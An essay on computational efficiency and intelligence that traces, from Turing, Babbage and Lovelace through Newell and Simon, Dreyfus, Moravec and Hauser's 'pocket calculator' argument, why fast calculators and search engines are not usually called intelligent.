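# Computational Efficiency and Intelligence: Why Calculators and Search Tools Are Not Usually Called Intelligent

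## Speed, scale and intelligence: the question and its terms

Computational efficiency is the amount of work a system does for the time, steps or memory it uses. Intelligence has no agreed definition, though most proposed definitions mention reasoning, learning or coping with new problems. In everyday life people treat efficiency as a sign of intelligence. A teacher who watches a child add a column of figures in a few seconds will probably call the child bright. A computer adds the same column more than a million times faster, and a search engine finds one page among billions in less than a second. Yet few people would call a pocket calculator or a search engine intelligent.

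That could be a double standard, or quick arithmetic could be evidence of some further ability in a child but not in a machine. Deciding between these explanations requires care with the words "fast" and "efficient", which have several meanings even in school arithmetic.

### One sum done three ways

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, used the sum 15 + 18 + 21 + ... + 54 in a 1948 report on intelligent machinery. He was retelling a story in which the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, as a schoolboy, wrote down the answer to such a sum at once. The historical evidence for the story is thin, though the arithmetic is sound either way. Brian Hayes collected over a hundred versions for *Gauss's Day of Reckoning* (American Scientist, 2006) and concluded that they all go back to an 1856 memorial volume, which gives neither the numbers nor Gauss's method.

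The series has 14 terms, each 3 larger than the one before. The straightforward way to find the sum is to add the terms in order: 15 + 18 makes 33, adding 21 makes 54, and the total continues through 78, 105, 135 and so on until the thirteenth addition gives 483.

A shorter way uses a pattern in the numbers. The first and last terms, 15 and 54, add up to 69. So do 18 and 51, and so does every further pair, working inwards. The fourteen terms make seven such pairs, so the total is 7 × 69 = 483. The same total comes from the formula (15 + 54) × 14 / 2, which works for any series with equal steps if the first term, last term and number of terms are replaced. For a series of a million terms, adding the terms one by one takes 999,999 additions, while the formula still takes three operations.

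Someone can also work out the answers beforehand and store them in a list, so that no arithmetic is needed when the question comes. One line might read "first term 15, step 3, 14 terms, answer 483". A list that pairs every possible input with its answer is called a lookup table, and its user only has to find the right line. If the first term, the step and the number of terms can each run from 1 to 1,000, the table has a billion lines, and it still doesn't cover a series that starts at 1,001.

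### Four kinds of efficiency

All three methods give 483, so the answer alone is not enough to tell which one was used. They differ in what they use up. Raw speed is the number of elementary operations a system carries out per second. A computer that performs a billion additions a second does the thirteen additions in about 13 billionths of a second, using the plainest method. Scale is how much data, or how many possibilities, a system can go through, and the billion-line table depends on it. Economy of method means reaching an answer in fewer steps by using the structure of the problem, as the pairing of terms does.

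Raw speed can substitute for an economical method, which is probably one reason people confuse the two. Hayes tried adding the numbers from 1 to 100 by hand and found it hard to keep adding them one by one, because the units digits in each group of ten add up to 45 and anyone doing the work soon notices the pattern. He suspected that only a student with a computer or a programmable calculator would ever perform all 99 additions, and that the plain method might be best for this student, since a clever program takes no less time to write and check.

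This partly explains the puzzle. Few people can do thirteen additions in their heads in two or three seconds, so a child who says "483" that fast has very likely seen a shortcut. The listener infers from the speed that the method was efficient. That inference fails for a machine, which is fast enough to do without a shortcut.

Learning efficiency is how little experience a system needs to acquire a new skill. Two pupils may use the pairing formula equally well and equally fast, even though one learned it from a single worked example and the other needed fifty. Some researchers consider this central to intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, quote the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it had. A pocket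 calculator has no learning efficiency to measure, because it acquires no new skills however many sums it does.

### Algorithms and two senses of "search"

An algorithm is a set of rules that leads from a question to an answer in definite steps. Adding the terms in turn is one algorithm and the pairing formula is another. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing compared the digital computer to a human clerk who must follow a book of rules exactly. In the machine, a stored "table of instructions" replaces the book. This table holds steps to carry out, whereas a lookup table holds finished answers. Turing added that, "considerations of speed apart", one digital computer with a suitable program and enough storage can do the work of any other. A faster machine running the same program therefore gets the same answers sooner. Speed can determine whether a calculation is feasible,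 since one that would take a thousand years is of no use, but it doesn't change what the rules can produce.

The word "search" covers two activities. A search engine does retrieval, which means finding stored items that match a request. Present search engines also contain parts that learn, and some put a machine-written answer above the links, but the puzzle concerns retrieval. A chess program does problem search, which means generating possible solutions and testing them. The sum becomes a problem of this sort if one asks how many terms of 15 + 18 + 21 + ... it takes to reach 483. Trying one term, then two, then three, and so on finds the answer on the fourteenth attempt. This is brute force, a problem search with little or no selection, and it relies on raw speed and scale. A person might instead guess that the terms average about 30 and start with 16 of them. That gives 600, which is too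 high. Trying 15 terms gives 540, and trying 14 gives 483 on the third attempt. The guess about the average is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that narrows a problem search without guaranteeing success. A good heuristic is a form of economy of method.

### Narrow and general competence

A pocket calculator has narrow competence, meaning that it is extremely good at a small family of tasks. General competence is skill across many kinds of task, including ones the system was not prepared for. Google DeepMind researchers drew a similar distinction in their table of "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes an adapted version. The adapted version defines "narrow" as a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks" and "general" as a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It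 classifies the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow systems of a very high level, and puts calculator software at the lowest level, "Level 0: No AI".

The calculator's place in the table is odd. The higher levels rank systems against people, and a system at the top level outperforms everyone. A calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic, so its score cannot explain why it is at level 0. The way it works does not seem to explain this either, since the framework, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), is about what systems can do, not the processes they use. The researchers seem to have taken it as obvious that a calculator is not AI, which is the judgement that needs explaining.

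Two columns also describe breadth only coarsely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree and propose five levels, the highest for systems that can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks. A calculator ranks near the bottom of any such scale. A search engine is harder to place because it does one thing but is useful on every subject.

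### A definition from psychology

In 1986, two psychologists surveyed two dozen experts on intelligence and got two dozen definitions, as Gignac and Szodorai recount. A standard definition since then comes from *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement published in the *Wall Street Journal* during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ. Linda Gottfredson, a researcher at the University of Delaware, wrote the statement and invited 131 academics to sign it; 52 did and 48 declined, seven of them because they did not think it represented the mainstream. Its passages on IQ differences between ethnic groups remain bitterly disputed, but its opening definition is more widely accepted.

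The statement describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and being able to "learn quickly and learn from experience". It distinguishes this capability from "a narrow academic skill".

A pocket calculator solves problems, but only of one narrow kind, so it is far from general. It does not plan or learn from the sums it does. Whether it reasons is debatable, since following the rules of arithmetic correctly is at least close to drawing a valid conclusion. A search engine looks more general, but its breadth comes from the pages people wrote. Retrieval alone involves neither planning nor reasoning from those pages to a conclusion that none of them contains. Whether a search engine learns is less clear, because engineers can tune its ranking of results using records of what users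 click. Philosophers disagree about what it would take for any machine to comprehend complex ideas.

Gottfredson's definition mentions speed once, in the words "learn quickly", and does not mention the rate of calculation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry also gives speed a minor place. It treats thinking well as mainly a matter of apt concepts, true representation and correct reasoning, with quickness as a further virtue. Calculators are still relevant to the subject. The entry rates an electronic calculator as a better candidate for intelligence than an electric carving knife, because sums are intellectual work, and a better one than an abacus, because the calculator runs by itself.

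Gignac and Szodorai object that definitions like Gottfredson's are lists of examples with no unifying idea. They instead define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal, and distinguish it from achievement and expertise, which come from training on familiar tasks. Whether a calculator meets this definition depends on what counts as novel. It may never have computed 34,957 + 70,764 before, but its designers built in the procedure for every sum of that kind, and it cannot do kinds of calculation they left out.

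Researchers who measure AI systems have also had to decide how to treat speed. In 1997, Mark Gubrud made an early use of the term "artificial general intelligence" to describe systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed". Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, leave speed off their list of ten cognitive faculties, which includes perception, attention, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and would measure it separately. They argue that how fast a system solves a problem depends partly on its thinking strategies and partly on its hardware and network. In the terms used here, the first part is economy of method and the second is mostly raw speed.

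### The Turing test and language models

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

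Fast arithmetic does not help a machine in Turing's imitation game, because an instant, correct answer would give the interrogator a reason to suspect a machine. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for 34,957 + 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low.

Language models now do well at the test. They are neural networks trained to predict text, and they are the core of current chatbots and AI agents. A language model learns which words tend to follow which from a very large body of writing, and further training with feedback shapes its answers. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen tested several models, with nearly 500 participants in all, in the study behind UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026). Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a character to play, and 36% of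 the time when they did not. Bergen attributed the models' success to making the mistakes a person would make, and said the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

Those conversations lasted five or fifteen minutes. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit, and only one of their participants mistook the model, GPT-4, for a person. But Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no limit, used the newer ChatGPT 5.2, and held the games in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for the model. At the end, 17 of the 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges went wrong most often when they took colloquial Finnish as the mark of a human. The studies used different models and instructions, so the time limit alone cannot explain the different results. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the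 test shows whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world.

A calculator would fail the Turing test because it can't hold a conversation. That is little evidence about its intelligence, since a dog would fail too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Turing meant the test as a way to qualify for human-level intelligence, not to rule candidates out.

### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

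Suppose that a calculator displays 483. Whether it is intelligent depends on what it can do, over how wide a range and, on some views, by what means. Whether it understands depends on whether the figures mean a number to it or are only shapes that the rules produced. If they do mean a number to it, they have what philosophers call intentionality, the property of being about something. Whether the calculator is conscious depends on whether it feels or experiences anything at all.

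People often treat these questions as one, and some philosophical positions do connect them. The encyclopedia entry treats aboutness as central to intelligence, so a device whose symbols meant nothing to it could at most seem intelligent. Burnell and colleagues instead assess what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so. Philosophers also disagree about how feeling relates to thought. Descartes denied that animals feel because he believed that they do not think, whereas Aristotle held that the lower animals feel without thinking. Someone who says that a calculator cannot be intelligent because it feels nothing is taking a side in that dispute and needs an argument that intelligence requires feeling.

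## What the pioneers of computing and their first critics wrote

### Arithmetic as low-skilled work

Long before electronic computers, some educated people regarded arithmetic as work that needs little intelligence. In the 1790s the French government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony for a vast set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables. He based his plan on Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, in which each worker repeats one small step. A few leading mathematicians chose the formulas, a small group of trained calculators turned them into numerical instructions, and 60 to 80 others only added and subtracted.

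Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed the first automatic computing engines, held up Gaspard de Prony's project to calculate mathematical tables by hand as a model in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). By his account, nine-tenths of the people who did the adding and subtracting knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. He thought a machine could do their work, and had begun to build one, the Difference Engine, in the 1820s.

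A worker can extend a table of squares using only addition. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each difference is 2 larger than the one before. To find the next square, the worker adds 2 to the last difference, which makes 11, and adds 11 to the last square, which makes 36. Every further entry takes two additions. The method is efficient because a mathematician noticed this pattern, and the worker only has to add carefully, without needing to know that the numbers are squares.

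Lorraine Daston, a historian of science, argues in *Enlightenment Calculations* (1994) that projects like de Prony's helped end calculation's reputation as a sign of intellect. Eighteenth-century philosophers had considered it close to the best kind of reasoning. Once low-paid workers did it, and later machines, it came to look mechanical. If Daston is right, the low opinion of arithmetic is much older than the pocket calculator, and people did not invent it to protect their pride against electronic machines. A loss of prestige doesn't prove that a task is easy, since badly paid work can take great skill. Babbage's remark about mistakes is more direct evidence. If the people who know least mathematics add most accurately, accurate addition cannot depend on much mathematical understanding.

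### Lovelace's objection

Babbage later designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that he never completed. Ada Lovelace, who published notes on it in 1843, wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people know how to order it to do. In 1950, Turing estimated that the engine would have been about a hundred times slower than Manchester University's computer, itself one of the slower machines of its day. With enough storage, the engine could have run the same programs, and Lovelace's objection would have applied equally to both machines despite their difference in speed.

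The mathematician Douglas Hartree revived the objection when Britain began to build electronic computers. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016), a history of BBC radio talks on machine intelligence, describes his attempts to explain the new machines to the public. In 1946 Hartree credited them with "a limited amount of judgement", because they could test an intermediate result, for example by comparing it with another number, and continue differently depending on the outcome. But he rejected the name "electronic brain" because the programmer had to work out every possible course in advance. In 1951 he told listeners that the machine carried out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking".

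Hartree did not think this had to be true of every machine. He wrote that whether electronic equipment could learn was a "stimulating and exciting question", and Turing quotes the passage and agrees with it. On this reading, Lovelace was describing the machines she had evidence about.

In a 1951 broadcast, as Jones reports it, Turing accepted that a machine does only what its program orders, but denied that programmers always know what they have ordered. A year earlier, he had traced the opposite view to the false assumption that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. A person can learn the rules of chess, for example, and still be unable to find the best move. Turing had also put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict new answers from the old ones.

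But unpredictability is not originality, since a die is unpredictable too. Turing made a stronger reply in his 1948 report, the source of the sum of 14 terms in the previous section. He argued that crediting a machine's intelligence to its maker is like crediting a pupil's discoveries to the teacher. The teacher may be pleased with the lessons but has no claim to the results, unless the teacher passed them on. This comparison supports crediting a machine that learns, but not a calculator, because its designers supplied the whole procedure.

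### Berkeley's adding machine and Jefferson's sonnet

Other writers of 1949 drew the line for thinking much lower or much higher than Turing did. Edmund Berkeley (1949) drew it lower in *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*, a popular book about the first computers. He proposed to define thinking by behaviour because nobody could yet observe how a living brain thinks. He argued that people think when they add 12 and 8, and that anyone who found a dog or a horse that could add would say it could think. Since an ordinary ten-column adding machine can add, he concluded that a machine can think.

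Berkeley made the same argument about choosing a road at a signpost and about finding 305 Main Street in Kalamazoo on a map. The second task is retrieval, which a computer could do by storing the map as a long list of city blocks and searching it for the right one. A search engine therefore thinks, by his definition. He also expected that within a few years machines would know what was in libraries and tell people "very swiftly" where to find it.

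He was impressed by speed and reported that the American computer ENIAC did 5,000 additions a second, but his argument depends on the comparison with the dog rather than on speed. That comparison is weaker than it looks. A dog that could add would be astonishing because nobody had built it to add, and people would suspect that it understood something about numbers and could learn more. An adding machine gives no reason to suspect this, and its speed is no reason to think it has found a shortcut.

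Berkeley wrote that no computer could yet think intuitively, make bright guesses, work out all its own instructions, or perceive and interpret a complex situation around it, though a fox could do all of these things. Most critics of the time would have accepted this list, but they disagreed with him about whether machines had to be able to do these things before people used the word "think" for them.

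In *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons of England, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson (1949) would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. It would also have to feel pleasure at its successes and grief when its valves fused. He called merely signalling such feelings "an easy contrivance".

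That September Jefferson applied the standard to a robot. The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter had built wheeled "tortoises" that steered towards a light and backed away from obstacles. In a BBC talk that Jones quotes, he imagined a real tortoise finding one of them "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". *Can Machines Think*, an early article in the journal *Philosophy*, discussed the lecture and compared a machine that typed "I feel toothache" to one with a gramophone record inside.

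Turing had already answered the suspicion of a hidden recording. An oral examination tests whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion", and an examiner could question a sonnet-writing machine in the same way. If its poem began by comparing someone to a summer's day, the examiner might ask whether a spring day would do as well, and the machine might reply that the line wouldn't scan. Asked about a winter's day, which would scan, it might reply that nobody wants to be compared to one. A recording could not keep answering questions like these. On feelings, Turing argued that if the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, then nobody can know that other people think either.

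The oral examination is a good test for parroting, but it cannot detect grief over a fused valve. Jefferson required feeling, self-knowledge and intellectual achievement together, although a machine might conceivably have one without the others. His standard also excludes too much to explain why calculators are not usually called intelligent. An unfeeling machine that can discuss poetry fails it for the same reason as a pocket calculator, yet most people see a large difference between the two.

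### Discipline, initiative and the child machine

In his 1948 report, Turing wrote that a computer that carries out any program exactly has discipline in the most extreme form, but that intelligence also requires "initiative". People show initiative when no rule gives them the next step and they must find it themselves. Turing proposed to study initiative through searches for solutions to problems, and suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search.

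In his 1950 paper, Turing imagines looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Trying 51, 52, 53 and so on reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first attempt. Picking numbers at random avoids having to keep a record of those already tried, but may test the same number twice. Both methods are close to brute force. Someone who notices that the answer must be a square has only seven candidates, beginning with 64 and 81, and succeeds on the second attempt.

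Turing wrote that the rules permit a great many steps at each stage of a logical argument, and that the choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner". Both reason soundly, but the footling one proves things that lead nowhere. A calculator makes no such choice, because its procedure fixes every step. He supposed that intelligent behaviour departs from the "completely disciplined behaviour involved in computation", but only slightly, because behaviour without any discipline would be random.

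On this view, making a computer faster does not bring it closer to intelligence. Turing thought that machines probably needed no more speed even to play the imitation game, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. They still lacked a program for the game, which would have taken about sixty people, writing at Turing's own rate, fifty years to produce.

He therefore proposed to write a simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and educate it. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment signal less likely. These signals carry little information, so the teacher would also give instructions in some language. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to know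 little about what went on inside it, whereas someone who uses a machine for computation aims to know its state at every moment.

Turing also argued in the 1948 report that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. They feel little temptation to see intelligence in an object if they can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to follow no plan. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a machine is intelligent because one of them has discovered its rules. Later writers used the term "AI effect" for the related habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it.

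The BBC talks provide some support. Jones shows that a standard way to deny that computers think was to explain their elementary steps. In 1950, for example, the physicist Donald MacKay explained binary numbers and computer storage to listeners before concluding that a computer only appears to think. Jones objects that a similar account of the brain's elementary processes might be just as deflating. The zoologist J. Z. Young made a related point in his own 1950 lectures, arguing that dividing a living body into ever smaller parts misses how the parts work together, which is what matters.

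Turing's claim cannot be the whole explanation. Most people cannot say how a search engine ranks its results, predict which page will come first, or describe a calculator's circuits, yet they do not call either one intelligent. Believing that engineers can explain the device may be enough for them, but an explanation does not always remove the impression of intelligence. The same people readily call a chess player intelligent after the player has explained every move.

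### A dictionary of answers

The founders of artificial intelligence as a research field agreed with Turing that speed was not the main difficulty. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conceded that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain. But they thought the greater obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of existing machines.

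McCarthy and colleagues also objected to brute force, the method of trying all possible answers in order. They called it inefficient and wanted a theory that would measure the efficiency of a calculation, so that they could justify excluding this method. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of the four authors, wrote that a machine follows its rules "slavishly", without originality or common sense, and that the programmer often has to attack a problem laboriously when a little intuition or a reasonable guess would solve it directly.

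Two of the four, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, also soon found a problem with Turing's test. In the preface to *Automata Studies* (1956), a collection of papers, they imagined a machine with a "dictionary" containing a complete set of replies chosen in advance. The machine looks up a suitable reply based on each remark and everything said before it. With a good enough dictionary, the machine would pass the test, but they wrote that it would not fit the usual idea of thinking. They compared it to a person who has memorised the answer to a problem instead of thinking it out.

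The dictionary is a lookup table for conversation, and it would pass the oral examination that Turing relied on. A recorded sonnet fails at the first unexpected question, but the dictionary has an answer for every question. Shannon and McCarthy concluded that a definition of thinking must refer to how a machine arrives at its replies. The philosopher Ned Block later based a full argument on a similar machine.

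MacKay reached a compatible conclusion by a different argument. In *From Mechanism to Mind*, he argued that an artificial organism could in principle meet any test of "mentality" that looks only at its activity, but that doing so would not guarantee that it had a mind. A defender of Turing could fairly answer that nobody could ever build the dictionary, so any real machine that passes must work in some other way. But this practical objection doesn't affect the point about definition. If the imaginary machine would not be thinking, then good replies and thinking are different things, even if one never occurs without the other.

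### Newell and Simon on search

Shannon and McCarthy said that how an answer is reached matters, but they did not say which way is intelligent. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, of Carnegie-Mellon University, proposed an answer to that question after twenty years of writing problem-solving programs. They presented it in their 1975 lecture for the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, and published it the next year.

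Newell and Simon write in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* that a problem consists of a test for solutions and a generator that produces candidates. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes the test. In chess, the test for checkmate is simple, but no known generator produces only winning moves, so a player has to generate possible moves and evaluate them.

Their simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. With numbers in place of A, B, C and D, it might read 7X + 3 = 4X + 18. A crude generator produces 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the test substitutes each number for X. This method finds the solution, 5, on the sixth attempt. It would need 5,001 attempts to reach a solution of 5,000, and it would never find a solution that was a fraction.

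A better generator changes the equation itself, using only operations that leave its solution the same. At each step the program compares the equation with the form it wants, which is X alone on one side and a number on the other, and removes a difference:

- 4X is on the wrong side, and subtracting it from both sides gives 3X + 3 = 18.
- The 3 on the left is unwanted, and subtracting it gives 3X = 15.
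- X still has a coefficient, and dividing by 3 gives X = 5.

The procedure takes only three steps, whatever the size of the solution. Newell and Simon say that it shows "considerable intelligence" and that the generator of arbitrary numbers does not.

Most problems allow several continuations at each step, so the possibilities form a branching tree. If every position leads to B new ones, a search D steps deep has B to the power D branches at its end. With ten continuations per step, a six-step search has a million branches, and a computer ten times as fast can search only one step deeper in the same time. If the program considers only the three most promising continuations at each step, the six-step tree has just 729 branches. In the algebra example, B is 1, so the tree never branches.

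Newell and Simon reported that chess programs of the time sometimes searched trees of a million branches or more, while the strongest human players seldom explored more than a hundred. Grandmasters kept their searches small mainly by considering only the few moves in each position that were likely to matter, rather than by looking fewer moves ahead. Newell and Simon concluded that intelligent problem solving involves search, but that "amount of search is not a measure of the amount of intelligence". In their view, a problem is hard because solving it without enough intelligence would require a great deal of search.

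A searcher needs a source of information to narrow its search. If solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, one searcher could outperform another only through luck or raw speed, not greater intelligence. A chess master's information is largely in memory. Newell and Simon estimated that a program might need about 50,000 patterns to play at master level. This stored knowledge differs from a lookup table because a familiar pattern of pieces can suggest a good move in a position that the player has never seen.

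Sometimes describing a problem differently removes the need to search. A chessboard has 64 squares, and 32 tiles that each cover two neighbouring squares will cover it. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, 62 squares remain, and the problem is whether 31 tiles can cover them. Trying every arrangement would take what Newell and Simon call "heavenly patience". But the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each tile covers one square of each colour, so 31 tiles cannot cover the board.

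Newell and Simon also judged brute force an unpromising way to play good chess, although they knew of nothing in theory that ruled it out. The chess computer Deep Blue proved that forecast wrong in 1997. Its success doesn't refute their conclusion about intelligence, which concerned how well a program chooses what to examine. By that standard, a program that beats a grandmaster by examining millions of times as many positions chooses less wisely than the grandmaster, even though it plays better chess.

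Newell and Simon's lecture does not discuss pocket calculators, but its definition of a problem can be applied to them. A system has a problem only if it has a test for the answer and no immediate way to produce one. A calculator never has a problem in this sense, because its procedure leads directly to the sum. But the algebra procedure also leads directly to its answer, and people put the useful information into that procedure too. Newell and Simon credit it with intelligence because each step depends on comparing the present state with the goal. This is a real but small difference from addition, and the lecture gives no rule for how much of this comparison a system needs to count as intelligent.

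They named a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel of IBM among the few that performed at an expert level. Samuel had described it in 1959, and it was a clear answer to Lovelace, because after eight to ten hours of practice it played better than he did. He tried two forms of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions it had met, along with their scores, and looked them up when they recurred. In the other form, it played against a copy of itself and adjusted the weight it gave to features of the board, such as control of the centre, so that experience with some positions improved its judgement of new ones. Samuel supplied the rules and the list of features, and he kept the weight of an advantage in pieces fixed as a reference for adjusting the others, but he could not have written down the skill the program acquired.

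### What calculation leaves out

Everyday life mostly lacks the exact rules of checkers and algebra. Turing considered an argument based on this fact, using the example of traffic lights. A driver stops at red and goes at green, but a fault might make both appear together. Turing agreed that no list of rules can cover every such case, but he denied that this shows people are not machines. Their behaviour may still follow laws of nature, even if they have no complete set of rules to consult.

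The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the point about rules to criticize artificial intelligence, first in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that much human skill is know-how that people acquire by having bodies and living among other people, and that they cannot state it as facts and rules. In his account, a chess expert "zeroes in" on the important part of the board without first counting through the alternatives.

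Dreyfus agreed with Newell and Simon that grandmasters examine very few moves, but they disagreed about the reason. Newell and Simon thought that a program with enough stored patterns and good search methods could do the same, whereas Dreyfus thought that no collection of explicit rules would capture the skill. Later history largely supports Dreyfus on hand-written rules, since the programs that now recognise patterns best are neural networks, which learn to do this from examples. But these networks also show that a computer can have a skill nobody has managed to write down, which one would not expect from his critique if it is read as a judgment on computers in general.

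The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of "perception and mobility". This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. Newell and Simon had already reported that programs that had to recognise scenes, understand speech or steer robots were still far from human level.

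Moravec's explanation was that hundreds of millions of years of natural selection have made seeing and moving so efficient that people do not notice any effort, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people find it difficult. If so, the effort a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much processing it requires. Long multiplication feels like hard thinking but needs only a simple mechanism, while programmers failed for decades to make computers tell a cup from a chair, which people do without noticeable effort. The roboticist Rodney Brooks added that early researchers had taken intelligence to be whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging.

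The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox can predict which tasks will be hard for machines, and thinks it describes which tasks researchers find worth working on. Researchers pay little attention to very easy or hopeless tasks, which could make the remaining ones look like a pattern. This is a reason to be cautious about the evolutionary account, but not to treat arithmetic as a sign of intelligence again, since no one disputes that machines do sums easily.

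Computers now have many of the abilities that Dreyfus and Moravec found missing. Phones recognise faces and transcribe speech, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. Language models answer most everyday questions sensibly, including what to do when a traffic light shows red and green together, even though no programmer wrote a rule for that case. Physical skills have developed more slowly. Robots walk, run and sort parcels, but a robot that could reliably tidy any unfamiliar kitchen would still be remarkable.

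Computing speed contributed more to this progress than Turing expected. Moravec argued in the 1970s that computers were far too slow for perception, and he was largely right. The learning methods behind current image recognition and language models need more arithmetic than the Manchester computer of 1950 could have completed in a million years.

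## The argument that a pocket calculator thinks

Berkeley's claim that an adding machine thinks depended on his definition of thinking as behaviour, which a critic could reject. The philosopher Larry Hauser reached the same conclusion without a special definition. He presented his argument at an American Philosophical Association meeting in Chicago in April 1991, where the computer scientist William Rapaport replied. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) contains the essay, Rapaport's comments and Hauser's rejoinder. Hauser (1993) published the essay under the same title in *Minds and Machines*.

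Hauser names his calculator Cal and argues as follows:

- Calculating is thinking.
- Cal calculates.
- Therefore, Cal thinks.

Both premises sound like common sense. A pupil working out 34 × 17 in her head can truthfully say she is thinking, and people commonly say that calculators add and multiply. The argument does not depend on speed, since a calculator that took a minute for each calculation would also satisfy the premises.

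Hauser also notes that philosophers used to deny that animals have minds because animals cannot do such things as mathematics, although they see and feel. Hauser finds it ironic that critics of artificial intelligence now deny that computers, which do mathematics, have minds because they do not see or feel.

### Why the premises are hard to deny

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that a word changes its meaning during the argument. Hauser expects most critics to say that "calculates" means one thing for people and another for Cal, because Cal lacks something that real calculation needs. He insists that they apply the same requirement to people, and he rejects any requirement that implies that people do not think or that nobody can tell whether they do.

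One argument that calculators don't add uses a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Goff (2021), in *Can Calculators Add?*, imagines a basic calculator that can handle only numbers below 100. He defines an operation called "quus", which gives the same results as "plus" for numbers below 100 and gives 5 otherwise. Every answer the calculator can produce fits both operations, so Goff concludes there is no fact about which one it performs. The same argument applies to better calculators, because they also have a limit on the numbers they can handle.

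But brains are finite too, so by the same reasoning no physical fact about a brain settles whether its owner is adding. Goff accepts this and infers that mathematical thought is more than the physical working of the brain. Someone who believes brains do the thinking can't apply his argument only to calculators. Alex Popescu, a reader who commented on the essay, objected that engineers know a calculator's mechanism as well as its answers. If the circuits process every column of digits the same way, a larger machine of the same design would still give sums, not fives. A sceptic could still ask why the larger machine must have the same design.

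Michael Kirchhoff, who wrote *The Idealized Mind* (2025), argues in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley* that there is no evidence that nervous systems literally compute, but he does not conclude that no physical system computes. If he is right, a calculator could be a clearer case of computation than a brain.

The other premise is that calculating is thinking. Rapaport points out that this is false if "calculating" means computation of every kind, and also if the premise means that all thinking is arithmetic. Hauser agrees that some thinking isn't arithmetic, since his cat knows where her food bowl is but can't add. He claims only that anything that does arithmetic is thereby thinking. A critic who denies this must say what else is going on in the pupil when she works out 34 × 17. Hauser considers four candidates: consciousness, autonomy, intentionality and unity of mind.

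### Consciousness and autonomy

One might object that the pupil is really calculating because she experiences doing it, whereas Cal experiences nothing. Hauser replies, much as Turing replied to Jefferson, that by this standard people would have to doubt whether anyone else thinks, which they do not seriously do.

This is not enough to support Hauser's conclusion. People may infer that others are conscious because their bodies and behaviour are similar, just as a doctor may diagnose an infection from a fever without seeing the infection. Cal has neither a similar body nor similar behaviour, so a critic can make consciousness a requirement for thinking without doubting that other people have minds. The critic must still explain why arithmetic in particular requires consciousness, and Rapaport remarks that nobody knows whether it does.

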